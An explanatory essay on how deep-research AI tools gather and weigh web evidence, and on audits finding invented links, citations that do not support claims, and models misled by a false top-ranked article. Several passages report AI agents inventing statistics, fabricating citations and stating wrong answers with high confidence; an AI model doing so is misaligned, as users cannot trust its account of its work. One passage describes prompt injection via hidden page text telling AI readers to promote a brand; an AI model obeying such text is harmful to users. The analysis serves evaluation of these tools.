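# Delegating research to language models: how deep-research tools judge evidence on a user's behalf

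## How deep-research tools work and what the user hands over

Deep-research tools are language-model systems that plan an investigation, search and read the web over many steps, and write a structured report with links to its sources. A run takes minutes, while an ordinary chatbot answer takes seconds. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity and Mistral all offer one.

An ordinary search engine returns a list of links and leaves the user to read and evaluate them. Weiss (2026), in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*, describes this older routine as "Search, Click, Read, Extract, Report" and the newer one as "Prompt/Ask, Verify, Synthesize". A deep-research tool does the clicking, reading and extracting, so the user sees its judgement of the evidence but very little of the evidence itself. The model therefore acts as an epistemic proxy, weighing evidence on the user's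 behalf.

The design goes back to models that learned to use a browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search, click links, scroll and quote passages by issuing text commands, and then to answer questions from those passages. Human raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. The team warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, and that the training rewarded references raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly.

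### The products in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool proposes a plan that the user can edit before the search begins. She can limit the search to sites she names, add files and connected apps, and interrupt a run to change its focus. The finished report comes with a list of the sources used and an activity history.

Google has several versions. The one in the Gemini app also starts from an editable plan, uses Google Search unless the user deselects it, and usually takes five to ten minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Google Search has a related tool that asks clarifying questions and then works for about five minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced two agents for developers in April, one faster and one more thorough. They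 wrote that the same infrastructure powers research features in the Gemini app, NotebookLM, Google Search and Google Finance.

Anthropic's version is called Research. It is available to paying users and can read their email, calendar and documents if they connect them, according to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*. Microsoft's Researcher covers the web and a company's own files, and can run on OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, on Microsoft's blog, gauravanand (2026) described a mode called Critique, which combines OpenAI and Anthropic models and separates writing a report from evaluating it. Administrators can turn Researcher's web search on or off, but as of March 2026 they could not block or allow particular sites. Perplexity's mode is also called Research, according to TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude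 vs. Perplexity* (2026). According to Mistral's *Deep Research*, that feature is moving from the company's old Chat tab to a newer product, Work, where it will continue as a "skill".

### One question, from plan to citation

Most makers of deep-research tools publish little about how the tools get from a question to a report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, is an exception. Its figures are for models several generations old, but Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, developer documentation current in November 2026, describes the same basic loop of planning, searching, reading and repeating.

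Suppose someone who sleeps badly asks whether magnesium tablets would help. A lead model plans the research and splits the question into parts: whether magnesium helps people fall asleep faster, for whom, at what dose, and with what side effects. It gives each part to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions and working memory. Anthropic told its lead model to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The subagents' work depends heavily on how the lead model words their instructions. When early versions gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

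Someone doing her own research also starts with a rough plan and changes it as she learns. Half an hour in, she might notice that all the trials recruited people over sixty, and start asking a different question. The lead model can change its plan too, and can send out new subagents when it finds a gap. But the user approves the plan at the start, when she knows least about the subject, and she learns why it changed only if the tool keeps a log and she reads it.

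The tool then runs its searches. Google's faster agent typically makes about 80 per task and its more thorough one up to about 160, at an estimated cost of one to seven dollars per task. Anthropic found that its agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so it now tells them to begin with short, broad ones. Someone who types the queries herself sees what they return and how little there is. If the same three pages turn up whatever she types, she has probably hit a data void, a topic on which people have published so little that a few pages supply every answer. In a finished report, those three pages can look like three independent citations.

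Users mostly don't see the searches that found nothing. Weiss points out that "I found no evidence" may only mean that the tool did not try the right database, language or archive. Someone who does the research herself knows where she looked. Google advises developers to instruct the agent to state when figures are unavailable rather than estimate them, which suggests that the agent does not reliably do this without being told.

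Each search returns more pages than the subagent will open, so it has to choose. Testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents consistently picked content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. The company added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions and reports that this helped. That guidance, written by an AI company, now shapes the reports of everyone who uses the tool.

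The user rarely sees what the model passed over. The United Nations University published an early test in which Perplexity's tool scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources, none of them relevant. One trial of an old version is poor evidence about the quality of today's tools, but it gives an idea of how much a tool can discard between scanning and citing. Someone reading a page of search results sees the titles they reject, and can tell at a glance which results are user-generated content, meaning pages the public can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

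Once a subagent opens a page, it works mainly from the text. A human visitor also sees the advertisements, the button for buying tablets beside an article on magnesium, and perhaps a hospital's crest. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), a paper on people and AI as one cognitive system, lists polished design, search ranking, popularity figures and signs of institutional vetting among the cues that shape people's trust in a web page. Not seeing the design can protect the user, because a polished look is easy to produce and can mislead her. But she also won't know that the site sells magnesium tablets unless the model mentions it.

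Research agents have no legal right to bypass paywalls, so they rely too heavily on work that is free to read, as Jaradeh and Auer observed in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* in November 2025. A psychologist's 2025 blog post, *What you see is all there is*, takes its title from Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the mind's habit of building a complete story from whatever information it has. The post applies the phrase to reports that read as complete even though the tool could not reach much of the best journalism and science. A person who runs into a paywall at least knows that the article exists, and can often read its title and summary. Access has since improved for some users. OpenAI's tool can now connect to licensed data services, and Google is working with the financial-data firms FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook. These connections help analysts whose employers subscribe, but do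 little for someone at home asking about magnesium. Jaradeh and Auer propose that tools alert users whenever a paywall leaves a gap in the coverage.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so each subagent condenses what it has read before passing it to the lead model. WebGPT used the simplest form of this step. After browsing, it wrote its answer from only the question and the passages it had quoted. In Anthropic's system, the lead model works from the findings that subagents return. Suppose a subagent reads a trial with forty participants and reports that magnesium helped people fall asleep faster. If it leaves out the size of the trial, who funded it or the researchers' own doubts, the lead model can recover those details only by sending a subagent back to the page.

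In the synthesis step, the lead model turns these findings into a report and settles disagreements between sources. Someone who reads five web pages about magnesium can see that two favor it, two oppose it and one is noncommittal, but someone who reads the report sees only as much of that disagreement as it includes. Haas and Tadepalli wrote that Google had worked on teaching its agent to consult varied sources and weigh conflicting evidence. Even if the agent does this well, the reader gets its conclusion and has to guess how evenly balanced the evidence was. The main clue is the report's wording, which is reliable only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right.

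Deep-research tools can add citations after the report is written. In Anthropic's design, a separate agent takes the finished report and the collected documents and looks for the places where citations belong. A link beside a sentence therefore marks a passage that the agent matched to the sentence afterwards, which may not be the passage that led the model to write it. Audits have found links to pages that don't exist and links to pages that lack citation support, meaning that they don't contain what the report claims. Google recommends that users review the citations. Anthropic's help page describes Claude's citations as easy to check, "so you can trust Claude's findings".

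Readers can check a report's links to test what it includes, but the links don't show which pages the tool rejected or which searches failed. Seeing those would require something like the audit trail that Jaradeh and Auer call for, which would link every statement to the exact query, a stable identifier for the source and the reasoning step that led to its inclusion. ChatGPT's activity history provides some of this information. Google's agent can stream summaries of its reasoning to developers, but the setting is off by default. The companies that build these tools need such records too. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor choices of source or broken tools were to blame until they added full tracing.

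### Evidence, and evidence about evidence

Suppose the tool finds a trial in which people who took magnesium fell asleep sooner than people who took a placebo. This is first-order information because it bears directly on whether magnesium works. Second-order information bears on how far to trust other information, such as a note that a tablet manufacturer paid for the trial or the journal's later retraction of it. It can also raise trust, as when the laboratory has a long record of results that other groups have repeated.

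The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways evidence can count against a conclusion like the trial's, and most later writers use his distinction. A second, larger trial that finds no difference between magnesium and the dummy pill is *rebutting* evidence, which is evidence that the claim is false. A retraction notice explaining that the wristbands recorded sleep wrongly is *undercutting* evidence, which shows that the trial is not a reliable reason to believe magnesium works, though it may still work.

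Simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose the sleepless reader starts at even odds that magnesium works, and the first trial's result, taken at face value, is four times as likely if magnesium works as if it does not. Her odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the wristbands turn out to be worthless, the factor of four drops to one and she returns to 50%. If instead the trial stands but the larger one appears, and its result is eight times as likely if magnesium does nothing, her odds fall to 4 to 8, about 33%. Some people mistakenly treat a retraction as proof that the treatment fails, while others note the retraction but still believe the trial's result. A report can make the second mistake on a reader's behalf by mentioning the retraction in one paragraph and counting the trial among the supporting studies in another.

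False material on the web also reaches a model in two forms. The first is a misleading document, which looks credible and supports a false conclusion but gives the model no instructions. For example, a professional-looking page from a "sleep institute" might claim that trials have found magnesium as effective as prescription sleeping pills, when no such trials exist. The second is prompt injection, which is text in a page that someone has written as an instruction to the model. A page might include a line in white letters on a white background that tells any AI system reading it to recommend one brand of tablet. Google warns its developers about hidden text of this sort in uploaded files.

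Hidden instructions and misleading claims call for different defences. A model should ignore instructions from a web page whatever the page is about, so a developer can at least try to train the model to do that or filter the instructions out. That doesn't work for the sleep institute's page, because it consists of plain statements, just as a good page does. The only protection is to weigh it against other sources and whatever is known about who wrote it. A human reader would never see the instructions in white letters, but the sleep institute could fool her as easily as it could fool the model.

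### Relying on other people's knowledge

People already let others weigh evidence for them, as a patient does when she takes her doctor's word about magnesium. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has that evidence. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work behind the result alone, so even the physicists had to take much of it on trust from each other. Hardwig concluded that deferring to people who know more is often rational, and that a layperson who insists on working everything out for herself will often end up with worse-founded beliefs.

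Hardwig's argument applies, though, only if a layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked where a layperson could get them when two experts disagree. Suppose a sleep researcher recommends magnesium and the family doctor calls it useless. The patient can't simply judge their arguments, because these rest on claims about physiology and statistics that she can't check. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other; the number of other experts on each side; what third parties think of the two, usually in the form of credentials; their interests and biases; and their track records.

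None of the five is easy to use. A fluent reply may show only that someone debates well. Agreement from additional experts helps only if they formed their views somewhat independently, since ten followers who repeat their teacher add nothing to the teacher's word. Goldman had most hope for track records, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims, such as whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, even without knowing how to calculate it.

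Most of this is second-order information, and a deep-research tool needs it when choosing among pages. Ten websites that copied one press release about magnesium pose Goldman's problem of the ten followers, and the model has to detect the copying from the text of the pages. The user faces the same problem in deciding whether to trust the tool as an expert. She can ask about its maker's interests and what outsiders think of it. To judge its track record, she needs cases where somebody has checked its reports against their sources.

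## Audits of the citations in deep-research reports

Citations can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the tool. Suppose a report cites a web page for the claim that a 2019 trial found magnesium helped people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner. The page may not exist. It may describe a trial of melatonin, or a magnesium trial that found no effect. Or it may match the claim, but the claim may still be wrong because the trial was badly run or larger trials have since contradicted it.

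A program can detect a missing page in a second by requesting it. A person or a model has to read the cited page to find out whether it supports the claim. If the page supports a false claim, catching the error requires knowing what the rest of the literature says.

Early tests covered AI search products, which are quicker than deep-research tools. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of these products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The products answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Their makers have since replaced the underlying models, and later audits cover whole deep-research reports.

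### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to load the links that models had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none, meaning that the model had probably made the link up.

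The deep-research reports came from 2025 versions of Google's and OpenAI's tools, each of which answered 100 research questions. Of Google's 11,309 links, 18.5% were dead and 13.3% had no archived copy. For OpenAI's 4,121 links, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. Google's tool cited about 113 links per report, so a typical report had about 15 links with no archived copy, which probably never existed. A typical OpenAI report had one or two.

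Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent links more often than models that answer after an ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two deep-research tools, and the gap mostly reflects the poor results of Google's, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research links. OpenAI's rate was below the average for ordinary search. The team also calls its rates of invented links lower bounds, which seems too confident, because the web archive they used misses many real pages and their method counts any of those that go offline as invented.

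None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search were stale, so all of them were apparently made up. The team suspects that these models wrote addresses without having retrieved the pages. In a separate set of 168,021 links from newer models, the share of dead links varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead 4.0% of the time in mathematics and 17.4% of the time in medicine.

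Invented links are easy to fix, so companies have little excuse for tools that still cite nonexistent pages. The team wrote a short program that tests a link and checks the archive, and let three models use it to correct their own citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

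### Pages that don't support the claim

A working link does not show that the page supports the statement citing it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of citation support that many later studies use. Specialists in 22 fields wrote its 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs every cited statement in a report with its link, merges pairs that repeat the same fact, and then checks each page's text for support. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement.

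In June 2025, Perplexity's deep-research tool scored 90%, Grok's 84%, Google's 81% and OpenAI's 78%. Papernotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a third-party summary of a later version, gives 83% for Perplexity, 78% for Google, 75% for OpenAI and 33% for an open-source LangChain system running on GPT-5.

This measure ignores statements that have no citation, so a tool could score 100% by correctly citing a source for one sentence and citing nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary search scored 94% but gave only about ten supported citations per answer, while Google's deep-research tool gave 111. *DREAM* (2026), another benchmark, penalizes missing citations. Two open-source systems scored below 5 out of 100 on its citation integrity measure, mainly because they rarely cited any source for their claims. One of them, Smolagents, still had the highest writing and reasoning scores of the three systems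 tested.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also looked at uncited statements. They split each answer into statements, had GPT-5 decide whether each listed source supported each statement, and compared the results with the answer's citations. In their worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are right, so its citation accuracy is 57%. Those four are out of ten correct citations it could have included, so its thoroughness is 40%. One of its six relevant statements has no support in any listed source.

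The team put 303 questions to nine systems in August 2025, five of them deep-research tools. OpenAI's tool did best, with 79% citation accuracy and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. Google's citation accuracy was 50% in the results table but 40% in the text, and 54% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Perplexity's unsupported share was 97.5%.

The worst of these figures are hard to believe. The judge approved 58% of Perplexity's citations, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of Perplexity's relevant statements had support. The scripts that copied reports from the browser may have captured only part of the text, since they recorded about 24 statements in an average Google report, while Du and colleagues had counted more than 100 supported citations in one. The judge is also a weakness, because on a sample of 100 pairs its decisions correlated at 0.62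 with those of human annotators, which the team calls moderate agreement.

The two audits also rank the tools differently. OpenAI's tool came last of four in the first audit and top in the second, while Perplexity's fell from top to second-worst. The questions, judges and model versions all differed, so neither ranking is much use to someone choosing a tool. But even for the best-scoring tool in either audit, about one citation in ten pointed to a page that didn't support the sentence.

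Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found another problem that checking links can't reveal, since a report can cite every sentence perfectly and still give only one side of an issue. They took 168 of their questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and many were slanted, such as one asking why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. OpenAI's deep-research tool gave only one side in 55% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 95%.

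### Marking reports against a checklist

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, grades reports against checklists of what a good report should contain. Its 100 tasks come from requests that users made to Perplexity's tool in September and October 2025, and the team picked requests where users seemed unhappy with the answer. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, then helped write the checklists, which average 39 items per task. About half the items on a typical checklist concern facts, and about five concern citations. Gemini 3 Pro decided whether each report met each item.

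The top system, Perplexity's own tool running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67.9% for factual accuracy, 64.6% for citation quality and 90.3% for presentation. Google's tool scored 87.1% for presentation but only 54.9% for factual accuracy.

A report loses points for omitting a required fact as well as for getting it wrong, so a score of 67.9% doesn't mean that a third of the statements were false. The citation score also differs from the citation accuracy in the other audits, because reports earn points for citing the right primary documents.

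Perplexity came first on a test it had written, which is a reason for some suspicion, although the team sent a task back for revision whenever Perplexity's own tool scored above 90% on it. The choice of judge is a bigger problem. The winning system's overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems stayed the same, but for a user who wants to know how good a report is, and not just which tool is best, the answer depends heavily on the judge.

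Newer models score higher. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4% overall in June 2026, up from 77.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran both tests with the same Claude model as judge, so the improvement is probably real even if both scores are too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with that judge and 58.8% when OpenRouter used a Gemini model as judge. The leaderboard gives no separate scores for citations.

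### Where the mistakes enter

Scores for finished reports don't show which step went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the internal records of three leading open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. All three have roughly the design Anthropic described. Searcher agents extract or summarize web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and a lead agent, called the orchestrator in the study, assembles the report.

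The team compared sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received. They counted it as a mistake if an agent added something its material didn't support, relied on material without a citation, dropped a citation or gave too few citations. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and its verdict matched the human one on 76% of 50 test sentences.

Agents made few mistakes when they handled one page at a time. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes 3.8% of the time when they copied a passage from a page, but 62% of the time when they summarized all the pages from a search together. The rate for the researchers' notes was 71%. MS-Agent's searchers, which summarized pages one by one, made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. Most errors happen when agents combine sources, which is the part of the work that users most want to hand over.

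Of the sentences that needed a citation, 59% had adequate support in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's. The team traced 85% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. About three in ten of those were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, mostly made things up. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it.

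The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. This may partly explain why AI-Q's researcher agents were wrong in 71% of the sentences sampled but account for only 15% of the errors in its reports.

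The team tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. The other added a line to its instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Each fix raised the share of properly supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on a larger set of tasks, without making the reports worse. That is a good improvement for one added sentence of instructions, but about 30% of sentences still lacked proper support.

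Systems can also fail in different ways. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 review the full logs of two other open systems. Step Deep Research wrote claims its sources didn't support in 80 of 100 runs, often to fill a required section when it hadn't found enough evidence. In 23 runs it overlooked conflicts between sources or relied too heavily on one of them. Open Deep Research invented claims in 25 runs and strayed from the user's question in 51. That system also runs on GPT-5, so GPT-5 may have judged it leniently.

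### The same question asked ten times

An audit usually examines one report per question, and most users see only one. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's deep-research agent ten times on April 27, 2026. For each pair of reports, they compared the links and the entities, such as organizations, products and hacking groups. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of items that two reports share divided by the number that appear in either, so it ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

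The median overlap in links between two reports was just over 0.01. Since a typical report cited 79 links, two reports would have only about two in common. For entities the median was 0.12, or about 35 shared out of roughly 160 in each report. The reports overlapped most on countries and hacking groups and hardly at all on security products and techniques. The tenth report still contained new entities.

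This result comes from one question put to one tool, and a question with a narrower answer might give steadier results. Pykälä and Kaski also didn't test whether the reports reached the same conclusions, which can happen even when the links differ. If the reports agreed, the variety could be reassuring, because different sources would have supported the same conclusions. But a user with a single report can't tell whether its sources are the best available or just the ones that came up that time.

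### Claims that have support but are false

A sentence can match its source and still be false if the source is outdated, disputed or unusual. A tool can also draw a false conclusion from real documents, as in the MisKnow-Agent experiment. To find such errors, a checker has to compare the claim with other research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts do this.

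The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists and had each one propose research questions in areas where they had published as first author. Deep-research models wrote reports on those questions, and the specialists picked the three they felt most confident judging. The specialists then checked a sample of important or risky claims from each report. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification.

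The experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Of the 143 tests, 120 were false claims, so most of the experts' mistakes must have been errors they failed to catch. They had to pass the tests to receive full pay, but checking one claim properly can take hours, and they had dozens to check. Benchmarks often treat one or two experts' labels as the truth, so a tool would lose points for catching an error those experts had missed.

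Huang and colleagues propose letting anyone with better evidence challenge a label. When a checking model disagrees with the current label, it must submit its verdict and reasons. An auditor, either an expert or another model, compares these with the reasons on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The benchmark scores the model only after this audit. In the trial, the same experts audited three successively stronger checking models, and the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80%, then about 85%, then 90.9%.

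The experts didn't simply defer to the models. In the first round of auditing, the expert had been right and the model wrong on 23 hidden tests, and the experts kept their answers on 19 of them. On 40 others, the expert had been wrong and the model right, and the experts changed their answers on 32. Both had been wrong on another 16, and the audit corrected none of those.

The resulting benchmark also gives a rough idea of how common errors are in real reports. Of the test-set claims that the team had not altered, 27% were unsupported or contradicted by the literature. The team had deliberately sampled risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

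### Can automatic checking solve the problem?

Since experts miss so much, perhaps models should do the checking. Models can already check for dead links. To check whether claims are true, Huang and colleagues built an agent called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. Then it queries each document with follow-up questions about details that the summary left out, and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence.

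DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1, agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.4% of the time. The best earlier deep-research agent scored 69.1% and tended to accept nearly every claim. The best traditional fact-checker, which compares claims with short search excerpts, scored 58.5% and tended to reject claims when it couldn't find a matching excerpt. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% with GPT-5 and would probably do better with today's models.

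That is a large improvement, but the test favors DeepFact-Eval. Two of the three models whose arguments the experts had audited were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its reasoning helped shape the labels it was later scored against. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the models that challenge it, and they plan regular expert reviews to correct this. The agent also did well on older benchmarks by other teams, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

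Even if the scores are accurate, about one in seven of the claims that the GPT-4.1 version approved was unsupported. Someone who sees a tick beside every sentence will probably stop checking, and false citations have already appeared in published reports, including one from the consulting firm KPMG. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232, while Google's agents write the whole report for a few dollars. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the total to about $42, but accuracy falls to 76.3%. Prices will fall, but for now a company has a financial reason to check only some of the claims or to use a weaker checker.

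Using several checkers helps less than it might seem. When Huang and colleagues had models audit one another, the result was better than either model's work alone. But it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker model did the auditing, and they concluded that the evidence the models had found was limiting the result. DeepFact-Eval finds its evidence through Google Search. If a convincing false page ranks near the top, the checker may well read the same page that misled the research tool and approve the claim because of it.

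## One false page at the top of the search results: the Synthetic Web experiment

Anyone who wants to mislead readers can try to get a false page to the top of search results by tuning it for search engines or paying for placement. In *The Synthetic Web*, Microsoft researchers Shah and Ozgur (2026) asked language models the same questions with ordinary search results and with a single false article at the top of the first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

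### An invented web

Researchers can't control which page ranks first on the live web, and nobody has labelled every page there as true or false. A model may also remember the answer from its training, in which case a correct answer doesn't show how it handled the pages. So Shah and Ozgur used a language model to generate their own web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites, divided into four separate worlds.

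Each world has its own timeline and its own invented laws, studies and organizations. Its sites range from news outlets and research pages to blogs and conspiracy sites, and each has a set level of credibility and a political bias. For every topic, the generator produced a list of facts, articles that present those facts from different perspectives, and false claims with made-up statistics and quotations. How often a site publishes is unrelated to how reliable it is, so a model can't infer reliability from volume.

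Shah and Ozgur then generated questions with short, exact answers and threw out any that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition, for a total of 5,870 answers per condition.

The models had a search tool, which returned ten results with titles, snippets and domain names, and a tool for opening articles. They could use these for up to 100 rounds. In the hostile condition, the software put one false article, written to fit the question, at the top of the model's first search results. Every truthful article stayed in the index, and the model could keep searching up to the round limit.

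The worlds contained false claims in both conditions, and 43% of their sites had low credibility by design. Shah and Ozgur's description of the change as "one false article among thousands of truthful sources" therefore makes the worlds sound more reliable than they were. The unreliable material already there may be one reason GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong even with ordinary results.

### The $8.7 million penalty

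The paper's example question is about the maximum penalty per violation for running an unlicensed autonomous agent in regulated financial markets under an invented law, the Agent Accountability Act of 2026. The answer is $2.5 million. At least four articles give that figure, including a summary of the legislation and a news report that quotes the Treasury's guidance.

The false article comes from a low-credibility site called ai-policy-watch.example, under the headline "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know About DPALD". It puts the maximum at $8.7 million and cites an unpublished "Whitfield–Sato Compliance Review", which doesn't exist. It also accounts for the real figure by claiming that $2.5 million appeared only in an early draft and that legislators raised it before the act passed.

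That explanation makes the article much more dangerous than a wrong number alone would be. The $8.7 million figure rebuts the truth, while the story about the draft is fake undercutting evidence against every article that gives the right answer. A model that then finds four sources agreeing on $2.5 million has found what the false story would lead it to expect. A source that disagrees with all the others is also sometimes right. If legislators really had changed a penalty at the last minute, old articles with the outdated figure would outnumber the correction for months.

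Still, there were plenty of warning signs. The headline reads like one from a conspiracy site, the only source is an unpublished review, and the Treasury's guidance gives the lower figure. GPT-4o searched once, opened the top article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence, although the next two results had the correct figure. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

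### How far accuracy fell

Shah and Ozgur tested six OpenAI models. A tool call is one search or one opened article.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article first | Tool calls, ordinary results | Tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |
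| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two smallest models almost never searched, so their scores don't measure how easily they are deceived, and the experiment effectively tests only four models. Each model gave so many answers that chance can't explain the drops in accuracy, which were similar in all four worlds. GPT-5 lost the most points, but it also started with the highest accuracy. It lost 72% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 65% for o3 and 86% for GPT-4o.

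To test whether the false article had simply made the questions too hard, Shah and Ozgur had people answer 50 questions from one world using the same search and reading tools. The participants, who didn't know which condition they were in, scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article at the top.

The researchers present the human results only as a check that the task is possible, and the results don't support much more than that. The sample is small, and the arithmetic is a little odd, since 93% of 50 is 46.5. The same participants also seem to have answered each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so someone who had already looked up the $2.5 million penalty might well remember it when the false article appeared. The instructions were roughly fair to both people and models. Participants learned that the world was synthetic and that some articles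 might be plausible but false, while the models' prompt included "Be skeptical: not every source is reliable" and an instruction to compare sources.

### Stopping early, or reading widely and still getting it wrong

A careful person who finds two sources that disagree about a number will usually look for a third, but the models hardly searched more than usual. GPT-5's average rose from 6.45 tool calls to 6.61, and GPT-4o's stayed at about one. GPT-4o can't have opened any article in more than half of its runs, because searching takes one call and opening a page takes another. It must have answered from titles and snippets in those runs, so the run in the penalty example was more thorough than its typical one.

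A model that stops after one page may never notice a conflict, so GPT-4o might only need to read more. GPT-5's errors are harder to explain, because it made at least five tool calls in 62% of the hostile runs and still got more than four in five questions wrong. In one run it made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulatory changes and then put the events in the wrong order. In another run, o1 was too cautious. It made ten calls about the pricing of low-carbon computing and declared the data incomplete, though several articles contained what it needed.

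### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

The models also had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it rates at 90 are correct. It doesn't have to be very accurate overall, as long as it gives low ratings to the answers that are likely to be wrong.

Shah and Ozgur used two standard measures. For *expected calibration error*, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, measured the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If GPT-5 had claimed 90% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been about 25 points with ordinary results, where it was right 65% of the time, and about 72 points with the false article first.

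The *Brier score* for each answer is the squared difference between the model's confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o's 90% confidence in the incorrect $8.7 million penalty scores 0.81. The same confidence in the right figure would have scored 0.01, and 50% confidence scores 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong.

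Both measures got worse for all four models that used the tools. That follows almost automatically when accuracy collapses and confidence stays high, so it isn't really separate evidence of failure. But it matters a lot to the person relying on the answer. If a model that couldn't determine whether the figure was $2.5 million or $8.7 million had reported low confidence, the user would have known to check. In these runs confidence stayed high, so she had no warning.

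### Does ranking explain it?

Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that the models treat a page's rank as evidence of its reliability. They call this *positional anchoring* and connect it to earlier findings that models given a long text make more use of its beginning and end than of the middle. Their experiment compared searches with a false article in first place to searches without one. It didn't test the same article in a lower position, such as fifth, so the drop could have come from the article's position, its persuasive content, or both.

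They also call putting the false page first a "lower bound on vulnerability", which seems backwards. If rank matters as much as they suspect, that position is close to the worst case.

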